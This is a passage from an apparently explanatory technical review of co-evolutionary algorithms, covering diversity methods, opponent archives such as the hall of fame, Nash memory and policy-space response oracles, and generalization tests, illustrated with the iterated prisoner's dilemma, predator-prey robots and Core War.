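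Cartlidge and Bullock first tried this with strings of 100 binary digits. The string with more ones won each contest, and mutation favored ones in the parasites but not in the hosts. In a typical run at v = 1, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations, and the strings got worse. When the researchers repeated the run with the same random numbers but switched to v = 0.75 at generation 250, the populations stayed engaged.

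Their second experiment compared reduced virulence with shared credit for wins. Hosts had to match the parasites' digits, and a host could specialize in matching ones, specialize in matching zeros, or be a generalist. They describe a typical run for each of four conditions:

| | v = 1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without shared credit** | Hosts cycled between the two specialties, with some disengagement | Hosts became generalists |
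| **With shared credit** | Hosts split into two groups of specialists and stayed that way | Hosts split at first, then became generalists |

Shared credit kept the hosts varied but left each one vulnerable to half of the game. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that variety alone does not prevent disengagement, because every member of a varied population may still lose to every opponent.

Reduced virulence has the drawback of training hosts against weaker opponents. The best value of v probably changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to set it. *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence*, a later study, addresses that problem. The formula also can't restart selection once all parasites win every match, because equal scores give equal fitness.

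The formula can reverse the ranking of strategies if f is a payoff instead of a share of wins. In the six-player population, always defect has the lowest total payoff, but that is still 73 percent of the highest. At v = 0.75 its fitness becomes almost exactly 1, compared with 0.93 for always cooperate and 0.89 for tit for tat. Subtracting a baseline from the payoffs first would avoid this.

### Species in NEAT

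To sort networks into species, NEAT measures the distance between two genotypes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

W is the average difference between the weights of matching connections. D and E are the numbers of connections that only one of the networks has. E includes those numbered above the other network's highest number, and D includes the rest. N is the number of connections in the larger network. The designer chooses the three coefficients.

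Suppose one network has connections 1 to 6 and another has 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Connections 4, 5 and 6 count toward D, and 7 and 8 count toward E. If the matching weights differ by 0.3 on average and every coefficient is 1, δ is 2/6 + 3/6 + 0.3, or about 1.13. A network joins the first species in which its δ from a randomly chosen member is below a set threshold. If no species qualifies, it starts a new one. The program can raise the threshold when there are too many species and lower it when there are too few.

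NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. The number of children a species gets depends on the sum of these adjusted values, which equals the species' average fitness. If each strategy in the six-player population formed its own species, tit for tat would get 37 percent of the children, always cooperate 35 percent and always defect 27 percent. Allocating children in proportion to unadjusted fitness would give tit for tat 71 percent and always defect 13 percent.

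The weakness of δ is that it compares genotypes rather than strategies. Tit-for-tat networks with weights (1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) could end up in different species, while a grim network and a defector 0.05 apart would probably share one. If tit for tat occupied two species, its share of the children would rise from 37 to 54 percent even though no network played differently. Stanley and Miikkulainen used the champions of different species as opponents, reasoning that they were sure to be diverse. The threshold guarantees that the champions' connections and weights differ, but their strategies could still be the same.

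A designer can also keep groups apart by location. Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026), in *Niching Agents in The Core*, divided 120 simulated spaceships into four groups of 30 and confined each group to one quarter of a map, where the ships evolved by shooting one another. Separation produced different specialists, but the groups from the two quarters with fewer obstacles later beat visitors to their own quarter and also won as visitors in a neighboring one.

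### A bonus for unusual behavior

The most flexible method adds a bonus for novelty to ordinary fitness:

f′ = f + w · (average behavioral distance to the k nearest neighbors)

The weight w sets how much novelty counts. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) gives the standard version of the distance term, which measures a player's distance to its neighbors, drawn from both the current population and a store of earlier players. The stored players are used only for this comparison and play no matches. The original form of novelty search uses only the distance term and ignores fitness.

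If the diversity bonus has too large a weight, selection preserves strategies that have no merit beyond being unusual. Suppose a population has four grim players, one tit-for-tat player and one player that defects first and then does the opposite of its opponent's previous move. Against grim, this last player gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, then cooperates for the remaining eight rounds while grim defects. The table shows each strategy's average score over ten-round matches, including self-play. The bonus is based on each strategy's two nearest neighbors.

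| | Grim | Tit for tat | Opposite of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 31.8 | 28.2 | 11.3 |
| Average distance to two nearest neighbors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fitness with w = 20 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
| Fitness with w = 40 | 31.8 | 38.2 | 41.3 |

With w = 20, the bonus protects the tit-for-tat player, whose score is only a little below the best. When w is above 27, the opposite of tit for tat also outranks grim, and when w is above 34 it ranks first, although it earns about a third as much as each of the other players.

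No single weight on the diversity bonus suits a whole run, because the bonus's effect depends on its size relative to differences in score. When everyone cooperates and all scores tie, even a tiny bonus decides who reproduces, which can be harmful. If the bonus uses the average distance to the whole population, the rarer of two tied strategies always gets more, which pushes tit for tat and always cooperate toward equal numbers. Half the population would then be unconditional cooperators, more than the 4/9 at which defectors can invade. Using only the k nearest neighbors limits this effect, because the bonus disappears once a strategy has more than k copies.

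The store of earlier players discourages cycling by giving little reward for returning to an old strategy. The drawback is that a player also gets little reward for rediscovering retaliation after the population has lost it.

A program can avoid choosing w by treating novelty as a separate objective in Pareto selection. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* does this, and reports that evolution did not reliably produce working networks without the extra objective. However, Pareto selection doesn't solve the problem in the table. Grim has the best score, the opposite of tit for tat has the most novelty, and tit for tat is between them on both, so none dominates another and all three are on the front.

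### Archives of good but different players

Quality-diversity methods keep the best player of each type instead of ranking all types together. The best known is MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviors into cells and stores at most one player in each. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, who used it to evolve programs for the game Core War, describe the procedure. It starts with some random players and then repeats four steps:

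1. Pick a stored player at random.
2. Copy it with a mutation.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and find the cell that matches its behavior.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the player already there.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the cells could depend on how often a player cooperates after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. With a one-round memory, the opponent has just cooperated in two of the four possible histories (CC and DC) and defected in the other two (CD and DD). The sixteen possible rules then fall into nine cells.

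| | Never cooperates after a defection | Cooperates in one of the two cases | Always cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates after cooperation** | Tit for tat | Two rules | Always cooperate |
| **Cooperates in one of the two cases** | Grim and one other rule | Win-stay lose-shift and three other rules | Two rules |
| **Never cooperates after cooperation** | Always defect | Two rules | Opposite of tit for tat |

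Tit for tat can't displace win-stay lose-shift in this archive, however well it scores, because they occupy different cells. Win-stay lose-shift competes only with the three other rules in its cell: its own opposite, the rule that repeats the player's last move, and the rule that always changes it. The opposite of tit for tat also has a cell to itself, so it stays no matter how badly it plays. The archive is therefore a good source of mutations and varied opponents, but many of its members would be poor choices as the final player.

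The designer also has to choose the cells. A different grid could put grim and tit for tat in the same cell and lose one of them. If players cooperated with a set probability after each of the four histories, dividing each probability into ten ranges would give 10,000 cells, and most might hold nothing useful.

In co-evolution, a stored player earned its fitness against earlier opponents, so a newcomer may win or lose a cell only because it faced different ones. The program has to retest stored players when opponents change, or hold the opponents fixed for a while, as Kumar and colleagues did within each round of evolution.

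Dominated Novelty Search, which doesn't use cells, keeps a weak player if no fitter player behaves like it. Nisioti and colleagues combined it with a genetic algorithm, using a second network to learn which features of behavior to compare. In one task, an agent had to find a single rewarded path, and from time to time the researchers changed which actions led along it. The algorithm found the path again after 57 percent of the changes, compared with 11 percent without the novelty method. The task involved one agent, so the result shows only that a varied population can adapt quickly to a sudden change. In a game, that change might be a new kind of opponent.

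In the same experiments, only the best individual benefited, and more novelty also meant more forgetting. Averaging the weights of all the networks gave a player that could solve none of the tasks the networks had solved separately, so the program needs some way to pick the right network.

### Raising the mutation rate

Raising the mutation rate is the simplest way to add variety, since it requires no measure of distance and no extra matches. Chong and colleagues tried rates of 5 to 25 percent per table entry. Going from the lowest rate to the highest raises the average number of changed entries from 0.85 to 4.25 out of 17, and cuts the share of children that are exact copies of their parents from 42 percent to less than 1 percent.

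Most of this variety is undirected. Selection by payoff still removes unusual players unless they score well, so the population keeps producing new variants without preserving the useful ones. Iliopoulos and colleagues found that high mutation rates can also destroy cooperation. Chong and colleagues mention the compromise of raising the mutation rate only when measured diversity is low.

### Varied partners for cooperative play

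Recent work on cooperative games uses diversity for a different purpose, zero-shot coordination, which means working with partners an agent has never met. Researchers first build a varied population of partners and then train one agent, the cooperator, to work with all of them, hoping that it will also work with new ones. The partners don't have to win or survive selection by the cooperator, so the designer can choose how varied to make them.

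Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, compare several ways to build such a population. Fictitious Co-Play trains agents from different random starting points and keeps half-trained versions, so partners vary in skill. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) rewards variety in the actions of the population as a whole. CoMeDi adds partners that score poorly when paired with the existing ones, so the population contains incompatible conventions.

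Unlike a distance between moves, CoMeDi's measure depends on what happens when two players meet. In the table of behavioral distances, tit for tat is equally far from always cooperate and always defect. But in a ten-round match, tit for tat and always cooperate earn 60 points between them, while tit for tat and always defect earn 23. A measure based on joint scores separates these two pairs, but it would not distinguish tit for tat from always cooperate, because they earn 60 points together and each strategy also earns a joint 60 with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, simply adding defectors could also satisfy an objective based on joint scores.

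Teiletche and colleagues instead compare descriptions of strategies in words. They argue that measures based on movements can treat two cooks as different because they take different routes through a kitchen, even if both only carry onions. In PopGen, a language model writes many descriptions of possible partners and selects the best. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers e, scaled to length 1. The diversity of the population is the average over all pairs of

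distance = √(2(1 − e₁ · e₂))

where e₁ · e₂ is 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones. Two descriptions with a product of 0.5 are therefore 1 apart.

Different descriptions are useful only if they make sense in the game and lead to different play. Nonsensical descriptions could score very well on diversity, so PopGen also has the language model select for quality. The language model then writes a program for each description. Another model checks the program's play against the description, and if they don't match, the language model revises the program.

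The researchers tested the cooperators with partners that people had scripted without language models. Cooperators trained with PopGen had the highest average reward in all four games. The next table gives each cooperator's reward with the test partner it did worst with, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Game | PopGen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
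| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| Collecting food together | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.49 ± 0.08 |
| Hunting alone or together | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.21 |
| Cooking | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.3 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

PopGen's advantage is clearest in the hunting game. In the landmark and food games, its lead over the next best method is much smaller than the variation between runs. In the cooking game, its results varied so much that some runs must have gone badly.

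In all four games the two players share one reward, so a partner may be clumsy or unhelpful but never gains by exploiting the cooperator. A population built for the prisoner's dilemma would also need partners that cooperate until they can gain by defecting. Such partners could easily be described in words, but a measure based on moves would detect them only if its list of histories included the point where they switch to defecting.

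## Keeping old opponents and choosing whom to play

Diversity terms protect players that are still in the population. With an archive, current players must also face strategies that selection has removed, so they still need the skills that worked against those strategies. The designer has to decide which old players to keep and how often to use each one as an opponent.

### Why old opponents prevent forgetting

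In a fully cooperative population, tit for tat and always cooperate score the same, so the population can drift toward always cooperate, which lets defectors invade. If every player also plays a ten-round match against one stored defector, tit for tat gets 9 points from that match and always cooperate gets 0. Selection then favors retaliation even though nobody in the population defects, which counteracts the drift.

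Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the hall of fame in 1997. It stores the best player of every generation, and new players face a random sample of these champions. Sampling keeps the number of matches per generation constant. With 30 players and 600 generations, samples of ten take 180,000 matches, while playing the entire archive every generation would take 5.4 million.

Keeping only recent champions is simpler but gives less protection. Nolfi and Floreano's robots faced champions from the previous ten generations and still cycled through strategies. In the best run, abandoned strategies returned only after about 20 generations, so ten generations of champions were too few. Miconi and Channon add in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that champions from neighboring generations tend to be similar once evolution stabilizes, so they provide little variety.

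A full hall of fame keeps every past champion, but each one has less influence as the archive grows. Suppose defectors were the champions for the first 20 generations and cooperators have been ever since. A random sample of ten champions contains no defector about 10 percent of the time at generation 100 and 66 percent of the time at generation 500. By generation 500, the newest champion also appears in only 2 percent of samples.

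Miconi and Channon call this growing influence of past opponents "ossification", and warn that it tailors selection to the history of one run. They cite Nolfi and Floreano's finding that, in more complex settings, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, but robots evolved without one did better when the two kinds competed. The hall of fame had improved performance against ancestors without a matching gain in general ability.

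Miconi and Channon's own method has no separate archive. It repeatedly picks two players at random, has them compete, and removes the loser if it has lost N times. Good players stay longer, so the population keeps some of its older members. With two populations, the basic version led to severe disengagement. They solved this by having two members of one population play the same opponent and counting the higher scorer as the winner. This comparison would also suit the prisoner's dilemma. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, tit for tat would score 30 points and always defect would score 14, although always defect wins more matches.

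### Rock, paper, scissors with a memory

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the choice of opponents matters. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. At each step, the program adds the move that scores best against the chosen opponents. If two moves tie, it adds the one it didn't add last.

| Opponents in each step | Champions, in order |
|---|---|
| Only the latest champion | Rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, and so on forever |
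| All earlier champions, weighted equally | Rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, and so on |
| The equilibrium mixture of earlier champions | Rock, paper, scissors, then no move scores above zero |

The latest champion always plays a single move, so some other move always beats it. Against a mixture that plays each move one third of the time, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often, so switching moves gains nothing.

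With equal weights, the champions keep changing, but the archive approaches this balanced mixture. After 15 champions it holds four rocks, five papers and six scissors. However large the archive gets, the best new move wins only one more match than it loses against it, an average of 0.01 points a match after 100 champions. George Brown proposed this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951 for solving zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

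The final champion still plays only one move, so it is easy to beat if the designer keeps it and discards the archive. The final player has to choose at random among the stored strategies to benefit from the balance.

The search finds all three moves sooner with the equilibrium mixture. When the archive contains rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, because paper beats rock, so the best reply is scissors. Once all three moves are in the archive, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third and the search can stop.

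### Archives that guarantee progress

Random sampling from a hall of fame doesn't guarantee progress. Other archives do, but only toward a stated goal. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) describes choosing this goal as the starting point for designing a co-evolutionary algorithm. Two common goals are the highest average result against all opponents and a Nash equilibrium.

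De Jong's MaxSolve algorithm (2005) searches for the agent with the highest average score. It limits the size of the archive by removing opponents that are redundant or dominated. On a test problem, it was more efficient than an archive for Pareto selection over a range of settings.

The highest average score is not always the right goal. In rock-paper-scissors, every move averages zero against the three possible opponents, so always playing rock counts as a solution. Always defect has the best average in ten-round matches when the opponents are one each of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat.

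The Nash memory pursues an equilibrium instead. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, designed it to prevent forgetting. It stores the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture, with their weights, and keeps a separate reserve of other old strategies. An update has four steps:

1. Play new candidates against the current mixture.
2. Combine any candidates that beat it with the stored strategies and the reserve.
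3. Compute the equilibrium of the game among all of these.
4. Store the strategies that have positive weight, move the others to the reserve, and drop some if the reserve is full.

In Watson and Pollack's game with pairs of numbers, (5, 5), (6, 2) and (3, 3) beat one another in a cycle, so the Nash memory gives each a weight of one third. If the search then finds (7, 6), which beats all three, the new mixture contains only (7, 6) and the others move to the reserve. The memory thus keeps a balance among strategies only until the search finds one that is better overall.

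This version works only for symmetric games. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games where players have different roles.

The guarantee that the stored solution never moves away from the goal holds only if the search supplies sufficiently varied candidates. Yo and de Jong point out that it sets no limit on how long progress takes, so reaching a useful solution could take an impractical amount of time.

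Another difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma is that its equilibria can differ in value, so an archive can reach its goal by settling on a poor one. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria are worth the same to a given player, so it doesn't matter much which one the program finds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the only strategies are always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, universal defection is an equilibrium worth 10 points per ten-round match, and universal tit for tat is another worth 30.

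*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes a different way to stabilize selection, which uses a reference marker to judge progress across generations and replaces the marker only when set criteria are met. One threshold depends on the scale of the game and its equilibria, which designers usually don't know in advance, so a second procedure adjusts the threshold during the run.

### Response oracles

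A Nash memory stores whatever the search happens to find. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, also use the equilibrium to direct the search. With two sides, the procedure is:

1. Keep a set of strategies for each side.
2. Play every strategy on one side against every strategy on the other, and record the payoffs.
3. Use these payoffs to compute a mixture for each side, such as an equilibrium.
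4. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture, add it to the set, and repeat.

The training in step 4 can be an entire evolutionary run against opponents drawn from the mixture. The payoff table also grows, so when each side goes from 99 strategies to 100, the program has to test 199 new pairs.

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, adapted this method to a contest between agents and environments. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote programs that solved mazes, crossed obstacle courses or drove a simulated car. It also wrote new environments designed to make those programs fail. If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of program i in environment j, the method chooses weights p that maximize

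the smallest value, over all environments j, of Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ

For example, suppose the old program succeeds 90 percent of the time in the old environment and 20 percent in the new one, while the new program succeeds 30 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The new program alone has a lowest success rate of 30 percent. Using the old program in 5 of every 12 episodes and the new one in the rest raises the lowest success rate to 55 percent.

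In the experiments, the latest program often did worse in earlier environments, while the equilibrium mixture maintained its performance across them. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested three ways of using the stored programs on standard tasks not used in the evolution. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | Latest program | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
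| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The equal mixture did worst because it used weak early programs as often as later ones. Equal weights work well in rock-paper-scissors only because no move is better than the others. These results give little evidence that the equilibrium mixture handles new tasks better than the latest program. The two tied on all three mazes, which were simpler than the evolved ones, and the driving scores come from only two runs.

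### Four methods for predator and prey robots

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca compared three archive methods with one without an archive. They simulated predator and prey robots in an arena three meters square, and the prey's wheels could turn slightly faster. Each robot had a recurrent network with 23 sensor inputs, 25 internal units and two outputs that controlled its movement. An evolution strategy set the connection weights, testing 40 altered copies of each parent per generation.

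A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, with a limit of 1,000 time steps, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. The researchers ran each method ten times and stopped every run after 75 billion evaluation steps, so that all methods had the same amount of computation.

| Method | Parents on each side | Training opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | Ten random champions from all earlier generations |
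| Maxsolve* | 1 | Ten random champions from an archive limited to 25,000 |
| Archive* | 10, evolving separately | Ten random champions from an archive shared by all ten |
| Generalist | 80 | Ten members of the current opposing population |

Archive is the ordinary hall of fame. Maxsolve* adapts MaxSolve to games where strategies can beat one another in a cycle. It divides the run into ten phases and compares champions by their average results against opponents from each phase. When the archive is full, it removes a champion whose averages another champion matches or beats in every phase. Large archives worked best, so strict pruning did not help. Archive* adds variety, because its ten parents can develop in different directions.

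Simione and Nolfi introduced the Generalist method in 2021. It repeats these steps:

1. Test all 80 predators against all 80 prey.
2. Pick ten parents at random, and select the ten opponents that do best against them.
3. Copy the ten parents, and evolve the copies for 20 generations against only those ten opponents.
4. Test the results against all 80 opponents, and replace the worst parents with any newcomers that outperform them.

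The last step can reject a robot that improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70. With the published settings, these broader tests account for only about 5 percent of all matches.

Nolfi and Pagliuca then tested robots from the start of evolution and from ten later phases against opponents from all these points. With every method, robots usually did better against earlier opponents than against later ones. Later robots usually did better than earlier robots against opponents from phases later than their own. But only the Generalist method improved the robots in every phase. With the other three, performance rose more often than it fell.

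This explains an apparent conflict in the paper's abstract, which describes all four methods as leading to global progress in the long term, but only the Generalist method as producing global progress during evolution. The results support the more precise claim that all four methods produced progress over the whole run, but only the Generalist method did so without setbacks between phases. These comparisons used opponents from the same run, so they are indirect evidence of progress against all possible opponents.

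The final comparison is a stronger test of general ability. The researchers took one champion predator and one champion prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey. All but one of each champion's 40 opponents therefore came from other runs.

| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
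| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist champions were significantly better than those from every other method, as both predators and prey. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, but Maxsolve* was not. The paper's conclusion also ranks Archive* above Maxsolve*, but neither direct comparison between the two was significant (p = 0.112 and 0.044, with a threshold of 0.0167).

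Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey evolved by other methods, and two of the Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. Some robots with good average results still had specific weaknesses. One otherwise effective Generalist predator spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the Generalist method was responsible, because the method used both 80 parents on each side and a broader test before replacement, and no comparison separated the two. The advantage of Archive* over Archive is easier to interpret. Both sampled opponents in the same way, but Archive* had ten sources of champions. It also divided its computing budget among ten parents, so it had fewer generations to improve them.

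### Evolving programs for Core War

In their Digital Red Queen experiments, Kumar and colleagues evolved programs to play Core War against a growing list of past champions. In Core War, programs share a computer memory and try to make one another crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutated the programs, and MAP-Elites maintained variety within each round. Each round's champion joined the list of opponents for later rounds. Programs gained fitness by surviving, and gained it faster when fewer rivals were left.

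The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 steps to find a program that could beat it. Together, these specialists beat 89.1 percent of the human programs and beat or tied 96.3 percent (283 of 294). However, an individual specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average. The 96.3 percent figure counts a human program if any specialist beat or tied it, so a player could achieve it only by knowing which specialist to use against each program.

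For the longer experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human programs. They measured each champion's generality as the share of 317 human programs that it beat or tied one on one. Average generality rose over the rounds, but the paper plots the later averages without stating them. It gives exact figures for one selected program, which beat 80.13 percent of the human programs and beat or tied 84.54 percent. That program shows what the method can produce, but because it was selected, comparing it with the specialists' average of 27.9 percent would exaggerate the improvement.

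The researchers also varied how many past champions each new program faced. Facing the last ten instead of only the latest reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77 percent. Generality rose even when programs faced only the latest champion. But every round in those runs still used all earlier champions as starting material for new programs, so the result doesn't show that a method can discard old champions and still produce general players.

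Champions from independent runs also grew more similar in their results against the human programs, while their source code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Some of it could come from the rise in generality, since programs that beat most of the same opponents have similar records. Within each run, champions also changed less from round to round, which is partly to be expected, since each new opponent is a smaller share of the total.

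### Choosing old opponents for the prisoner's dilemma

The robot study and Digital Red Queen used contests in which players gained at their opponents' expense, not repeated matrix games. Some of their lessons still apply to the prisoner's dilemma: keeping only recent opponents can leave players unprepared for an old strategy that returns, rare opponents are chosen less often from a large archive, and success against training opponents may not extend to others. But in the prisoner's dilemma, training against an archive can also reward the wrong behavior.

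Suppose the archive contains unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, and selection depends only on ten-round matches against them. If more than 4/9 of the archive are unconditional cooperators, a player that always defects scores higher than one that plays tit for tat. In an evolving population, defectors would soon eliminate the cooperators they exploit and lose this advantage. Archived cooperators are not eliminated, so defectors can keep the advantage indefinitely.

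Stored defectors can cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example of 18 defectors and two tit-for-tat players, tit for tat leads by 14 points. Each additional match against a stored defector gives tit for tat 9 points and always defect 10, so the lead shrinks by one point. With more than 14 such matches, selection favors defection. A limited number of stored opponents should therefore supplement, not replace, opponents from the current population.

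An archive of recent champions from a cooperative population has little value, because tit for tat and always cooperate get the same score against all of them. One remedy is to choose opponents against which players' scores differ. Yo and de Jong credit an opponent with a distinction each time one player scores higher than another against it. In a weighted version, opponents that produce the same distinction split the credit, so two opponents get 1/2 each.

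| Opponent | Score of always cooperate | Score of always defect | Score of tit for tat | Distinctions | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 14 | 30 | 2 | 2 |

Of these opponents, only the defector distinguishes tit for tat from always cooperate, so it is the only one with any value once the population contains only those two strategies. The program would then keep the defector just when the population might lose its ability to retaliate.

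Yo and de Jong tested this idea on a problem small enough to check every answer. They evolved rules to determine which of two values was more common in a row of nine cells, which has 512 possible arrangements. The program co-evolved 100 rules with 64 test rows. One version scored both the rules and the test rows by their successes alone. Others weighted successes at 70 percent and distinctions at 30 percent.

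For the same number of tests, every co-evolutionary version found better rules than evolution that used all 512 rows in every generation, and the version with weighted distinctions did best. Each version had only ten runs, and the statistical comparison treated successive generations as separate observations, so the results are less certain than the extremely small p-values suggest. The problem also had a fixed set of correct answers, and its test rows couldn't cooperate or be exploited as players in the prisoner's dilemma can. The experiment supports choosing informative opponents, but in that game the designer still has to check which behavior those opponents reward.

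## Testing evolved agents against unfamiliar opponents

Researchers test robustness by stopping the evolution and playing the agents against unfamiliar opponents. They can choose these opponents in several ways, and an agent can do well against one set and badly against another.

### The procedure

1. Decide on the test opponents, the score and the number of runs before seeing any results.
2. Run the evolution several times from different random populations.
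3. Take one agent from each run by a fixed rule, such as the highest fitness in the last generation, and freeze its weights. A recurrent network can still update its memory during a match, but it starts each match afresh.
4. Play every frozen agent against the same opponents, and repeat each match if either player ever moves at random.
5. Report the average over runs, how much the runs differ, and each agent's worst results.

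A million test matches by one agent still describe only one run of evolution, so extra matches can't replace extra runs.

### The generalization score

Chong, Tiño and Yao, in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, gave this kind of test a precise form. An agent's true generalization score is its average result against all M possible strategies:

G = (1/M) · Σ g(j)

where g(j) is its result against opponent j. If strategies are definite rules that use only the last round, M is 32 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma (four responses and a first move), so the agent can play them all. With three levels of cooperation instead of two moves, M is 59,049, and with four levels it is about 17 billion. In large games, the tester draws N opponents at random and uses the average result against them, Ĝ, as an estimate of G.

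The likely error follows from two facts. If all results lie within a range of width r, their variance is at most r²/4, which occurs when half of them are at each end. Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives

P(|Ĝ − G| ≥ ε) ≤ r² / (4Nε²)

With 100,000 opponents and an error ε of 1 percent of the range, the right-hand side is 1/(4 × 100,000 × 0.0001) = 0.025, so the chance of an error that large is at most 2.5 percent. The bound does not depend on M, so a game with billions of strategies needs no more test opponents than a game with only a few.

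Actual errors are usually much smaller than the formula's limit. In the game with four levels, scores from samples of 500 opponents differed from the 100,000-opponent scores by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the formula allows 14 points at the 2.5 percent level. Hoeffding's inequality, which is often tighter for averages of this kind, guarantees the original accuracy with about 22,000 opponents.

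The bound applies to a single agent chosen before the test. If someone tests 30 agents, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than 1 percent could be as high as 75 percent. The score also depends on the encoding the tester uses to draw random strategies.

### Wins or payoffs

Chong and colleagues used two versions of the score. One is the average payoff per round. The other, the win score, is the percentage of opponents that the agent outscores, with ties counted as losses. They note in their later work on diversity that the strategy "always defect" gets the highest possible win score whatever the test opponents are.

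Win score and average payoff can also change by very different amounts. When Chong and colleagues evolved players for the two-move game, the average win score fell from 52 to 19 percent, while the average payoff fell only from 3.06 to 2.81. Many populations had drifted toward naive cooperation, and a player that always cooperates never outscores its opponent.

### Why random opponents are weak

Most random strategies respond badly to exploitation. If an agent always defects, 12 of the 32 one-round strategies end up cooperating with it for the rest of the match. The table shows average points per round in a long match with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

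| Agent | Against all 32 strategies | Against grim |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2.35 | 3 |
| Grim | 3 | 3 |

Always defect ties with grim in the random test and beats tit for tat easily. Against an opponent that retaliates, it does worst.

Chong and colleagues therefore built a second, stronger test set:

1. Draw a million random strategies.
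2. Play each against all the others and a copy of itself.
3. Keep the one with the highest total payoff.
4. Repeat the search 20 times to get 20 test opponents.

An evolutionary run of 600 generations with 30 players can produce at most 18,000 different strategies, so each test opponent has outperformed far more rivals than any evolved agent has met. The 20 test opponents also came from separate searches, which makes it less likely that they all share a weakness. In the game with four levels of cooperation, evolved agents won less often and earned lower payoffs against these opponents than against random ones.

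The method requires a lot of computation, since a full round robin among a million strategies takes about 500 billion matches. Scoring each candidate against a few thousand random opponents would need far fewer. The small final set is another limitation. With N = 20, the error bound from Chebyshev's inequality at the 2.5 percent level is 71 percent of the range, which guarantees almost nothing about how an agent would do against other strong strategies.

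Evolved agents can earn more points against stronger opponents. In the game with three levels, Chong and colleagues also built test sets from smaller searches. The agents earned more against the winners of searches among 10,000 strategies than against the winners of searches among 50 or 100, because the stronger opponents reciprocated cooperation.

### Champions from other runs

In a cross-test, the best agents from several independent runs play the best opponents from other runs. These opponents are unfamiliar but have also evolved for a full run, and nobody has to design them. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* drew each run's champions from the best robots of its last 40 generations. With ten runs per method, ten predators from one method could play ten prey from another, for 100 pairings.

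The results varied widely. Even the Generalist predators, which did best, had a standard deviation of 0.38 around their average of 0.57. A single pairing would therefore have been a poor guide to which method was better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cross-tests can't distinguish tit for tat from always cooperate if every run ends in cooperation. They also leave out any strategy that the runs' shared encoding can't represent. For example, champions made from a single unit will never face win-stay lose-shift, however many runs there are. Adding a few hand-picked opponents can solve both problems.

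### Strategies designed by people

Researchers can test different agents against the same opponents by using the strategies in the Axelrod library, many of which come from published work. If those strategies were not used in training, they provide a useful check on results obtained only against evolved opponents. However, they are not a representative sample of possible opponents, and a few of them can determine how the agents rank.

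*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalyzed Axelrod's first tournament, in which each match lasted 200 rounds. Mutual cooperation throughout a match earned each player 600 points, and mutual defection earned each player 200. The table compares tit for tat with the runner-up.

| Opponent | Tit for tat's points | Runner-up's points |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp's program | 597 | 310 |
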